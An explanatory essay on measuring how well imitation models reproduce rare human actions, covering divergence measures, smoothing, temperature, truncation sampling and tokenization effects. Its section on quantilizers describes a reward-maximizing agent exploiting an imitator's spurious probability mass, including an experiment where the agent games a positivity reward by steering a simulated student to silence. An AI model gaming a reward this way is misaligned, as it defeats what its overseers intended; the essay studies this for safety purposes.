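# Testing Whether an Imitator's Rare-Action Probabilities Match Real Human Behavior

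## What it means for an imitator to match rare human actions

An imitator is a model trained on records of human behavior to act as people do. Examples include language models that stand in for survey respondents or customers, and models that drive the surrounding cars in a traffic simulator. Developers usually judge an imitator by its common behavior, such as whether it gives the answers most respondents give or keeps the distance most drivers keep. Its rare behavior is harder to judge. People take some actions once in a hundred thousand occasions and others never, and a faithful imitator would match both frequencies.

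A *context* is the situation in which someone chooses an action, such as the conversation so far or the traffic around a car. In any context, people take each available action with some true probability, and these probabilities form the human distribution, P. The imitator distribution, Q, consists of the probabilities the trained model gives to the same actions. The *tail* is the set of actions that are each very improbable, whatever their total probability. *Tail fidelity* is agreement between Q and P on those actions, measured by the ratio of their probabilities as well as the difference.

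### What a tester has

A tester can sample from Q using only computer time, and can often get its exact values too. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of a single token is enough. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) read Q this way from models trained only to predict text. It prompted models tuned to follow instructions for percentages instead ("Option A: 30%"), because those percentages were closer to the human answers than the token probabilities were. Such a model has two Qs, the percentages it gives when prompted for them and the probabilities with which it gives each answer when prompted to answer directly, and a tester has to decide which to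 test.

The tester knows P only through a fixed set of recorded human actions, and that record may lack part of the tail. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the OmniBehavior benchmark from 2.12 million logged actions by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They discarded viewing times above the 99.9th percentile, which were probably idle playback, and removed interactions that a language model flagged as harmful, including hate speech. Both steps are reasonable for a public dataset, but an imitator that matched the cleaned record perfectly would still be wrong about any real behavior these steps removed.

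### Differences and ratios

The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. It equals half the sum of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all actions a, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The *KL divergence* is an average of logarithms of ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

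The order of P and Q matters, since KL(P‖Q) averages over what people do and KL(Q‖P) averages over what the imitator does. KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The *likelihood ratio* of an action or set of actions is Q divided by P, so a value above one means the imitator overestimates the probability.

Suppose an online shop has just refused a customer a refund. With invented numbers, the customer's next move might look like this:

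| Action | P | Q | Q − P | Q / P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the reason | 0.700000 | 0.700000 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts and leaves | 0.298999 | 0.298990 | −0.000009 | 1.00 |
| Threatens to sue | 0.001000 | 0.000010 | −0.000990 | 0.01 |
| Sends blank messages until the chat closes | 0.000001 | 0.001000 | +0.000999 | 1,000 |

The imitator sends blank messages a thousand times as often as people do and threatens to sue a hundredth as often. The total variation distance here is still just under 0.001, which most evaluators would call a near-perfect match.

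KL divergence is more sensitive, but the errors it picks up depend on its direction. KL(P‖Q) is about 0.0046 nats, almost all of it from the missing lawsuits. The blank messages have a weight of only one in a million in this sum, so they add almost nothing. KL(Q‖P) is about 0.0069 nats, almost all of it from the blank messages. If people never sent blank messages, KL(Q‖P) would be infinite, while KL(P‖Q) would barely change.

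Most evaluations of human simulators use forgiving measures. Hu and colleagues' score is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no closer to the human answers, in total variation distance, than a uniform guess. The best of the 45 models they tested in 2025 scored 40.80. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also compares populations by total variation distance, and reports that its main trends hold under KL divergence and two other distances. These measures are sensible for comparing how populations divide over a handful of survey answers, but they provide almost no information about an action with a probability of one in a hundred thousand.

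### Too little probability and too much

Because probabilities sum to one, if Q assigns too little probability to some actions, it must assign too much to others. Identifying those actions requires knowing P. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) created an artificial language for which P was known. They trained a language model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language to learn, so they could compute the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and compared log Q with log P on 500,000 fresh ones. The new models gave the fresh sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences.

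To find the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and substituting tokens, making up to 30 edits per sentence. The model assigned too much probability to the badly damaged sentences. It still assigned too little to genuine sentences, although training on 30 million sentences had reduced that error. The models were small by present standards and the language was artificial, so I would not assume that current systems make errors of the same size.

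The two errors did occur together, however. The damaged sentences are a clear example of *spurious actions*, which people never or almost never take but an imitator still assigns probability to. Smoothing and sampling temperature are among the causes.

On OmniBehavior, Chen, Xu and colleagues found that language models simulating users overestimated how often users act, for instance by liking or sharing a video, and lost the negative and unusual behavior that set individual users apart.

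An imitator that gives too little probability to things people really do misleads anyone who uses it as a stand-in for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little real frustration. When the service agent made a mistake, people pushed back, but the simulators quietly changed course. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones, and a developer who tested only on simulations would overrate the product. Frustrated customers are not rare, and if simulators fail to reproduce them, there is little reason to trust the same simulators on behavior a thousand times less common.

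A similar problem arises in planning, where a manager setting a safety margin needs to know how much people's responses vary. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that language models reproduced many of the average effects in operations-management experiments, but their responses could be far more concentrated than the human ones.

Underestimation also matters in best-of-N sampling, where a program draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that the method's success depends on the coverage profile, which is the probability, under P, of an action for which P/Q is at least N. In the refund table, this is 0.001 at N = 100, the share of customers who threaten to sue. KL(P‖Q) is the mean of the logarithm of P/Q, so it can be low even when Q severely underestimates some rare actions. When they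 trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. They note that neither quantity can generally be estimated from samples, because both depend on the unknown P.

An imitator that assigns too much probability to actions people avoid does modest harm if it acts only once per context. For example, the simulated customer sends blank messages in one chat out of a thousand, which gives a false alarm to someone estimating how often that happens. The harm grows when something selects among the imitator's outputs.

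### Selection and the quantilizer

A *quantilizer* is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of actions drawn from a trusted base distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a milder alternative to an agent that always takes the top-scoring action, since a flawed score may rank something disastrous first. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes how a quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top ones until they hold a fraction q of the base probability, and divides their probabilities by q so that they sum to one. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that if costs are never negative, the expected cost also rises by at most a factor of 1/q, which is 100 when q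 = 0.01.

The quantilizer's bound is relative to its base distribution, which in practice is Q. If a set of spurious actions has a Q-probability of 0.001 and scores highest, then with q = 0.01 it makes up a tenth of the top 1%, so the quantilizer chooses a spurious action 10% of the time. If the base were P, and the same set had a P-probability of one in a million, the figure would be one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio of 1,000 between Q and P therefore makes a spurious choice 1,000 times more likely. Best-of-N has much the same problem. Among 100 draws from Q, at least one comes from the spurious set about 9.5% of the time, and it is then selected because it scores highest.

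Giving probability to actions that people never take is even worse. The safety argument assumes that human behavior is acceptable on average, but that average doesn't limit how harmful these other actions could be. Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability to an action absent from the base distribution, its performance has no lower bound.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a good imitator must leave some probability on actions its demonstrator would never take, if it reasons carefully about its own uncertainty. In a novel context, it lacks the evidence to rule out many of these actions. An agent trained to maximize a reward can then seek them out, even under a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator. Suppose a person never takes some action, the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times, and the agent copies the imitator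 exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the imitator's error, KL(P‖Q), is about 0.001 nats, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. A language model, Mixtral, served as both the student and the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. It drifted toward saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half the full reward. Ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something to which the imitator gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubted that teachers stay silent in even one of every 22,000 real conversations. Their doubt is plausible, but it is a guess about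 P, which they had not measured.

An imitator can also be designed to err in the safer direction, by underestimating the probabilities of actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator asks a human for help. Such an imitator would suit a quantilizer but would be a poor simulated customer. As of 2024, Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable way to build it.

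### One action, a class of actions, an action in one context

"Rare" can describe three different rates, and an imitator may match people on one of them while failing on another.

The *rate of one action* is how often people take exactly that action, averaged over contexts. In language, almost every individual action is rare. For example, in the artificial language of LeBrun and colleagues, the ordinary sentence "so what's going to happen?" had a probability of roughly one in 36 million.

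The *rate of a class of actions*, such as all replies that threaten a lawsuit, is the sum of its members' probabilities. A class can be fairly common even if each member is very rare, and an imitator can match the human rate for the class while giving its members very different probabilities. Suppose people spread a probability of 0.001 evenly over 10,000 ways of threatening to sue, and an imitator puts all 0.001 on one stock phrase among them. The likelihood ratio of imitator to people is 1 for the class but 10,000 for that phrase.

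The *rate of an action within one context* is the probability that P or Q assigns to it in that context. For example, human drivers might brake hard whenever a child runs into the road, which happens in one context out of 10,000, and never otherwise. An imitator that brakes hard with probability 1 in 10,000 in every context would match the overall human rate exactly, but it would fail to brake hard for nearly every child.

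A rate can also be defined for a class of actions within a single context. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this by defining, for each query to a language model, the probability that a sampled output shows some unwanted behavior. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the queries where that probability is highest, so the relevant percentile depends on the number of queries. The 99th percentile indicates the highest probability to expect among 100 queries, and the 99.99th indicates the highest among 10,000. A tester can estimate such a probability for Q by running the same query many times. But the human record often contains only one action from each context, which cannot show whether the person would have acted differently one time in a thousand.

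## How smoothing and sampling temperature create actions no human takes

Training favors imitators that give some probability to actions people never take. Developers train most imitators by maximum likelihood, in which the loss for each recorded human action a is −log Q(a), where Q(a) is the probability the model gave that action. If Q(a) is zero for even one recorded action, the total loss is infinite, however accurate the model is on other actions. Giving a little probability to actions no one takes barely raises the loss. Suppose a language model spreads a probability of 0.0001 evenly over its vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Its loss on ordinary tokens rises by about 0.0001 nats. When a person then writes a token that would otherwise have had zero probability, the loss is about 20 nats instead of infinite.

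If people write such unexpected tokens at a rate r, the average loss is lowest when the model reserves a total probability of exactly r for them. The model can therefore get the total right. But the training data does not show which unexpected tokens will come up, so most of the reserved probability goes to tokens nobody would write, and the few that people do write get too little.

The output layer also gives every token some probability. A language model computes a score z for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z) by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so each probability is positive too, unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

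A tester can measure this leak when the task's rules determine which tokens are impossible. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) trained models to write out the grammatical structure of sentences, a task in which only brackets and grammatical tags are legal. Two of the models put an average of 15.7% and 11.7% of their probability on illegal tokens at each step. Related models that received the brackets as input leaked at most 0.001%. The leak varied more than ten-thousandfold within a single project, so a tester can't assume a typical value.

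When developers know which tokens are impossible, they can set those probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves that this always brings the model closer to the true distribution in KL divergence. If the deleted probability is m, the improvement is −log(1 − m). When m is 0.0001, that is about 0.0001 nats, which provides only a weak training signal for removing it. Developers can't apply this correction to most human behavior because nobody has a list of the impossible actions.

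### A language model as a mixture

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, put this hedging into a formula. They treat the model's distribution over the next token x, in any given context, as a mixture:

Q(x) = λ · P(x) + (1 − λ) · U(x)

Here U is a nearly uniform *smoothing distribution*, and λ is the share of the mixture that comes from the true distribution. The formula is an idealization and rests on three assumptions:

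- U gives every token a probability within a factor of 1 ± δ of 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary and δ is a small constant.
- λ never falls below some constant near 1, for which they suggest 0.8 as an example.
- There is less smoothing in contexts where P has high entropy, meaning that many continuations are plausible. If the entropy is h, a token that people never write gets at most α · exp(−h), for some constant α.

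Hewitt and colleagues call the idea behind the third assumption, that models estimate high-entropy distributions better, "probably the most tenuous". They defend it by arguing that contexts such as the word "The" at the start of a document have high entropy because the training data contains many examples of what can follow.

With 50,000 tokens, λ = 0.8 and an exactly uniform U, a token that people never write gets a probability of four in a million. Smoothing contributes 20% of the total probability across all tokens. The likelihood ratio Q/P is about 0.8 for common tokens and grows without limit as P shrinks, reaching about 4,000 for a token that people write once in a billion times. For a single token, Q is never less than λ times P. The growing shortfall that LeBrun and colleagues found for rarer sentences must therefore build up over many tokens or have another cause.

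Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the damage with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting what followed those four words in its training text. Without smoothing, the model wrote a locally coherent passage about a quadcopter flight controller. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, a passage about a medical disorder broke into unrelated fragments, including "Volvo" and "prostate". A single word drawn from the uniform distribution had created a four-word history that never occurred in the training text. The model had no counts for that history, so it drew the next word from the uniform distribution too. Neural models generalize better from unfamiliar histories, so their text need not degrade this badly.

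Later work supports the general picture but disputes the near-uniform U. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) studies errors caused by the *softmax bottleneck*. A model computes its scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot set every probability independently. Some implausible tokens therefore get more probability than plausible ones, as happened when GPT-2 XL continued the word "Taylor". Finlayson and colleagues built a sampling method that uses this structure to decide which tokens to reject. When they restricted sampling to a few likely tokens, the method produced text closer to human text than a comparable threshold did, for all four sizes of GPT-2. Under looser settings neither approach was consistently better, and human raters preferred the new method only narrowly. These results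 are modest evidence that the errors have structure, and they come from models that are now old.

Uniformity determines how easily a cutoff can separate spurious tokens from real ones. Under the mixture model, a cutoff just above four in a million would remove every spurious token in the example. Finlayson and colleagues prove a similar guarantee without assuming uniformity. If Q is never less than exp(−δ) times P, where δ now stands for the largest underestimate in log probability, a cutoff of 1 − exp(−δ) removes every token that people never write. But if Q can be as low as 90% of P, that cutoff is 0.1, which would also remove most of what people do write. For the guarantee to hold at a cutoff of 0.0003, which is within the range used in practice, Q could never fall below 99.97% of P, and no language model is likely to be that accurate.

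### Leaks over a long sequence

Small probabilities of spurious actions add up because an imitator acts many times. If it assigns a probability of 0.0001 to spurious tokens at every step, the chance of writing at least one is about 9.5% over 1,000 tokens (1 − 0.9999^1,000) and 63% over 10,000. A simulated driver that chooses an action ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour. With the same probability of a spurious action at each choice, it would take at least one in about 97% of hours.

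This calculation assumes the leak stays the same throughout. If a spurious token leads the model into contexts unlike its training data, as in the 5-gram example, further errors become more likely. But a strange token is not always a spurious action. People make typing errors and paste the wrong text, and an imitator that never did so would also be wrong.

### Temperature

Developers usually adjust Q before sampling from it. The most common adjustment is *temperature*, T, which *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) defines as multiplying log probabilities by 1/T. That is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that they sum to one:

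Q_T(a) = Q(a)^(1/T) / Σ Q(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves Q's probabilities unchanged. If Q gives an action a probability of one in a million, then before rescaling, a temperature of 1.5 raises it to one in 10,000, and a temperature of 0.7 lowers it to about 2.7 in a billion.

Rescaling can change these figures greatly when the tail contains many actions. Suppose one action has a probability of 0.9, and 100,000 others have one in a million each, for a total of 0.1. At T = 1.5, each rare action has a probability of about nine in a million instead of one in 10,000. But the tail as a whole rises from 10% to about 91%, so most of the imitator's actions now come from the tail. At T = 0.7, the whole tail shrinks to about 0.03%.

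Temperature changes only Q, and it applies the same rule to genuine and spurious actions. Even if Q matched P perfectly, sampling at 0.7 would make nearly all rare actions far too rare, and sampling at 1.5 would make many of them too common. A language model's sampler applies temperature to each token separately and renormalizes each time, so raising a whole reply's original probability to the power 1/T does not give the reply's correct probability at temperature T.

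La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy between 0.7 and 1.3. In those six, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but wrong answers did not become more common. In a sample of responses from one of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, all those that hit the limit at 1.3 had degenerated into incoherent text, while those that hit it at 0.7 were still coherent.

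The other seven models lost at most 10 points. Hermes-3, trained from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B, lost half as much as Llama did. So a temperature that is safe for one imitator can seriously harm another's performance, even when they share a base model. However, the models were answering exam questions, and nobody compared their answers with human behavior.

### Truncation

*Truncation* removes low-probability tokens at each step and rescales the rest. It is the standard fix for incoherent text, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy in the models that collapsed in La Rosa's tests. The common rules differ in which tokens they remove, and the table shows how each would affect the customer from the refund example if each action were a single token. In that example, the imitator gives threats to sue a probability of 0.00001, which is far too low, and blank messages 0.001, which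 is far too high.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Threats to sue | Blank messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | The k most probable | Deleted | Kept |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | The smallest set of the most probable tokens whose total reaches p | Deleted | Deleted |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | Those with a probability above ε | Deleted | Kept |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | Those above ε or √ε · exp(−h), whichever is lower | Deleted | Kept |

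All four rules delete the lawsuits, and three of them keep the blank messages. No choice of settings would keep the lawsuits and delete the blank messages, because every rule deletes the least probable tokens first and Q wrongly gives lawsuits a lower probability than blank messages.

Each rule also fails in different contexts. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p (nucleus) sampling because a fixed k is too small when many tokens are plausible and too large when only a few are. Top-p cuts too much when one token dominates. Hewitt and colleagues point out that GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. Epsilon cuts too much when many words are plausible. After "The", top-p allows more than ten thousand words, many of which fall below any practical fixed cutoff.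 Hewitt and colleagues designed eta to lower the cutoff when entropy is high. They also warn that such methods can stop a model from mentioning names and topics that are already rare.

The order of temperature and top-p also affects which rare actions can be sampled. In the example with 100,000 rare actions, top-p at 0.9 keeps only the common action if it comes before temperature. If a temperature of 1.5 comes first, top-p also keeps about 89,000 of the rare actions. Top-k keeps the same tokens either way, because temperature does not change their ranking. La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, but most changes in the tail would not affect an accuracy score.

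Deleting a few tokens per step can rule out most whole replies. If people choose a deleted token at 1% of steps, a truncated imitator cannot produce 63% of their 100-token replies. If a held-out human record contains any deleted token, the truncated model's loss on that record is infinite. Developers avoid this by reporting the likelihood of the untruncated model, which is a different distribution from the one that produces the samples.

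Truncated text can still score as more human. MAUVE is a measure that groups texts by similarity and compares how human and machine texts divide among the groups. Hewitt and colleagues reported MAUVE scores of 0.373 for raw samples from GPT-2 medium and 0.920 for samples truncated by eta sampling. The raw samples were plainly bad, and truncation improved them. But because MAUVE compares broad groups, a model can score high while assigning zero probability to thousands of things people really write.

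Truncation may help little at ordinary temperatures. On six models whose accuracy held up, La Rosa found no truncation rule that improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, although he could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points. With such a model, plain sampling at a temperature of 1 is a sensible starting point for a developer who wants to preserve rare human behavior, though it also keeps any spurious actions already in Q.

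### What fine-tuning does to the tail

The mixture model describes a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. Most people who simulate human behavior use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to act as helpful assistants. These tend to make the opposite error, assigning too much probability to a few answers and too little to many other things people do.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. If the model's distribution Q equaled the human distribution P, the model would have about the same perplexity on human text as on its own samples. On Reddit conversations, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 13.2 on human comments and 19.3 on its own. Smoothing would produce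 a gap in this direction, because some of the model's own tokens come from its inflated tail. The instruction-tuned version had a perplexity of 23.2 on human comments and 6.9 on its own.

Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity, which overstates how close they are. On one set of chatbot conversations, the same base model's perplexity was 4.3 on what people wrote and 8.2 on its own text. They also note that base models sometimes produce replies that do not belong in the conversation. To fix this, they have an instruction-tuned model choose among several replies from a base model, which preserves most of the variety but changes Q again.

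Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced the concentration through successive training stages. They gave models a target probability distribution, asked for one random draw at a time, and measured the total variation distance between 200 draws and the target. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the distance rose at each of three stages after the base model, from 0.236 to 0.442. Further training of another base model, Qwen2.5, on text without instructions did not cause a similar increase, which suggests that instruction tuning is the cause.

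Raising the temperature cannot correct concentration this strong. On some tasks, the log probabilities of GPT-4o's top two answers differed by more than 14 nats. Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed a maximum of 2. A temperature that high would also shift much of the probability to the other tokens in the vocabulary.

The same concentration makes ordinary human behavior disappear from simulated surveys. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked panels of up to 500 simulated respondents to tick every option that applied to them. Across 11 combinations of model and survey, 66 of the 128 options received no ticks. In a survey about life events, two of the five models produced no respondents who reported visiting an emergency room, while 22.1% of real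 respondents reported a visit.

When Doudkin asked for the probability of each option instead, every option received a nonzero probability, but the lowest average on any national survey was 1.7%. A minimum that high is harmless for options that several percent of people choose, but if a similar minimum applied to an action with a true rate of one in 100,000, the estimate would be 1,700 times the true rate.

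In further analysis of SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models matched human answers better than base models on questions where people agreed, but worse where people disagreed. An instruction-tuned imitator may therefore look excellent in contexts with one dominant response. Every alternative is rare in those contexts, so a test of common behavior provides the least information about whether the imitator gives those alternatives the right probabilities.

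Studies that vary the temperature of simulated respondents have not found a setting that works generally. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), lowering the temperature made the average answers less accurate with every prompting method. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* found that raising it brought the spread of decisions closer to the human spread. But in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature above the default made the correlations between questionnaires less like the human ones for all three models. These comparisons all concern common answers, and a temperature that improves those can still be badly wrong for rare ones.

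*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that higher temperatures also produce more invalid answers, which researchers commonly discard. The simulations in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* allowed three attempts at a usable response and excluded the case if all three failed. This filtering removes some spurious actions from the results, but a deployed imitator without the same filter would still take them. A tester therefore has to sample with the deployed imitator's temperature, truncation and retry rules, and count the discarded responses as well.

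## How tokenization and action encoding create actions no human takes

People act in words and movements, but an imitator selects from the units its developers used to encode them. A language model outputs tokens, and a driving model may output numbered steering positions. An encoding can introduce actions that no person takes. It can also lead a tester to calculate the wrong probability for something people do.

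### One string, many token sequences

Most language models use *byte-pair encoding* to turn text into tokens. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large body of text into characters or bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary is big enough. To encode new text, it applies the same merges in the same order. For example, if the merges are c+a, then a+b, then ca+b, the string "cab" goes from c/a/b to ca/b to the single token cab.

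*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses this vocabulary to show that "cab" can also be spelled ca/b, c/ab or c/a/b. The encoder always turns a given text into the same *canonical* sequence, so human text enters training only in that form. But softmax gives every token some probability, so the model can still write "cab" in any of the four ways, and a reader sees no difference.

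The string's true probability under Q is therefore a sum:

Q(string) = Σ Q(t), over every token sequence t that decodes to the string

For "cab" the sum has four terms, and the one for ca/b is Q(ca) · Q(b | ca). Testers usually calculate only the canonical term, which is never higher than the true probability. If they compare token sequences, ca/b looks like a spurious action with an infinite likelihood ratio because no human record contains that sequence, even though the imitator has only written "cab".

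The number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the string's length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 ways to write "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary and more than 10^267 ways to write its own abstract. It also proves that calculating the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a large logic puzzle. Researchers usually estimate the sum by importance sampling, which here means drawing token sequences that spell the string and reweighting them.

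### How large the gap is

The gap looks small on average. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained models on news with a different kind of tokenizer. Counting many token sequences instead of one lowered perplexity from 22.62 to 22.56 on fresh news and from 179.20 to 175.87 (1.9%) on scientific abstracts. Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM and found that log-likelihood usually improved by less than 0.5%, and by 2% at most.

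These percentages are misleading when the ratio between probabilities matters. On Twitter posts, GPT-2's gap was 1.56%, or 0.0307 bits per character. Over a 140-character post, that adds up to 4.3 bits, so the canonical probability is too low by a factor of about 20. For news text of the same length, the factor is about 1.3.

Rare words account for much of the gap. In Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues estimated that the canonical form held more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of words, but less than half for 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic". Geh and colleagues give a more extreme example, "Hypnopaturist". Its canonical form had only 0.04% of the string's probability, while Hyp/no/patu/rist had 99.48%. A tester who used only the canonical form would therefore put the model's probability for the word 2,500 times too low. Unusual formatting may have a similar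 effect. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Wikipedia passage with odd spacing and line breaks for which GPT-2's canonical share was 2.7%.

Some published gaps may also be too small. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) scored 1,000 distinct noncanonical sequences per string. It started with sequences that split one canonical token in two, which hold much of the noncanonical probability. Because no sequence is counted twice, their total probability cannot exceed the true total. Importance sampling with the same number of samples gave estimates below this minimum in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and task. Chirkova and colleagues used a different sampling scheme, which gave quite precise estimates on sentences short enough for an exact calculation.

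Complete sampled texts often contain noncanonical tokens. Vieira and colleagues' figures imply that only about 40% of complete texts sampled from Llama-3.1-8B are canonical throughout. Geh and colleagues found that most of the noncanonical texts were not English, and many were code. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) reports that a commercial model sometimes returned the same text with different numbers of tokens, so customers who pay by the token can be charged different prices for the same text.

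A noncanonical token probably has little effect on visible behavior. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models cope well with noncanonical text in their input, so one such token does not necessarily disrupt what follows. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this robustness varies by language. Cao and Rimell also found that their model gave a repeated word much less probability when its encoding changed within a document than when it stayed the same.

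Developers can block noncanonical tokens during generation, as Vieira and colleagues propose. Like deleting other impossible tokens, this improves the fit to human token sequences, but it is less clear that it improves the fit to human strings. Deleting every noncanonical sequence would make "Hypnopaturist" 2,500 times less likely before rescaling. Vieira and colleagues warn that their method may penalize rare or unconventional spellings.

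### Broken prompts, broken characters and undertrained tokens

A prompt that ends in the middle of a token can cause visible errors. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model that, when prompted with "natural language processin", assigns "g" a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer always encoded "processing" as one token in the training text, so the separate tokens for "process" and "in" never came before a "g".

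Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied its opening words, stopping at a word boundary that fell inside a token. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B continued the sentence correctly 15% of the time, compared with 94% when the prompt stopped at a token boundary. Typical errors were an extra space or a missing character. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised accuracy to 100% by considering every valid token sequence that could cover the prompt.

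Chat systems avoid this problem because special markers separate the prompt from the reply. A tester can still cause it by asking an imitator to complete a recorded message from its first half. A space after "Answer:" in a survey prompt can cause it too, because many tokens begin with a space. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) uses a trailing space to illustrate the problem in GPT-2.

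The end of a reply can distort a calculation in the same way. After "natural language", the Llama model assigned a probability of 0.788 to "processing" but only 0.0000135 to the token sequence for "processin", although any text that starts with "processing" also starts with "processin". The probability of a token sequence can therefore be far lower than the probability that a reply begins with those characters.

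Some token sequences don't decode to valid characters. UTF-8, the standard text format, stores each character as one to four bytes, and some tokens contain only part of a character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that a vocabulary with such tokens always allows invalid output. For example, the hugging-face emoji takes four bytes, so a reply that ends after three of them is invalid. Vieira and colleagues note that popular software suppresses these errors by ignoring the bad bytes or replacing them. A tester can see replacement symbols and count them as spurious actions, but can't count bytes that the software ignored. Firestone and colleagues also show that decoding tokens one by one can give a different result from decoding them together, so a live display and a saved transcript may differ.

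*Undertrained tokens* are in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training data, often because developers built the tokenizer from different text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that they typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. One example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J. Training pushes the scores of these tokens down, so a model almost never writes them. If a person does write one, the model will assign it far too low a probability.

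An undertrained token can cause visible errors when it appears in the context, such as garbled text or invented content. Ordinary sampling would seldom find these errors because such contexts are rare. Land and Bartolo instead used the model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens, then tested them with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. In Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 2,540 candidates never reached a probability of 1%. A tester can use the same procedure to find contexts worth examining.

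### Steering, braking and other continuous actions

Similar problems arise when people act by moving a wheel, a pedal or a game controller. *Behavior cloning* trains a model to predict the recorded action from the situation. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of representing such actions in a simulated claw game, where the player picks a point in an image and wins a toy if the point is on one. The demonstrations were artificial, so the correct distribution was known.

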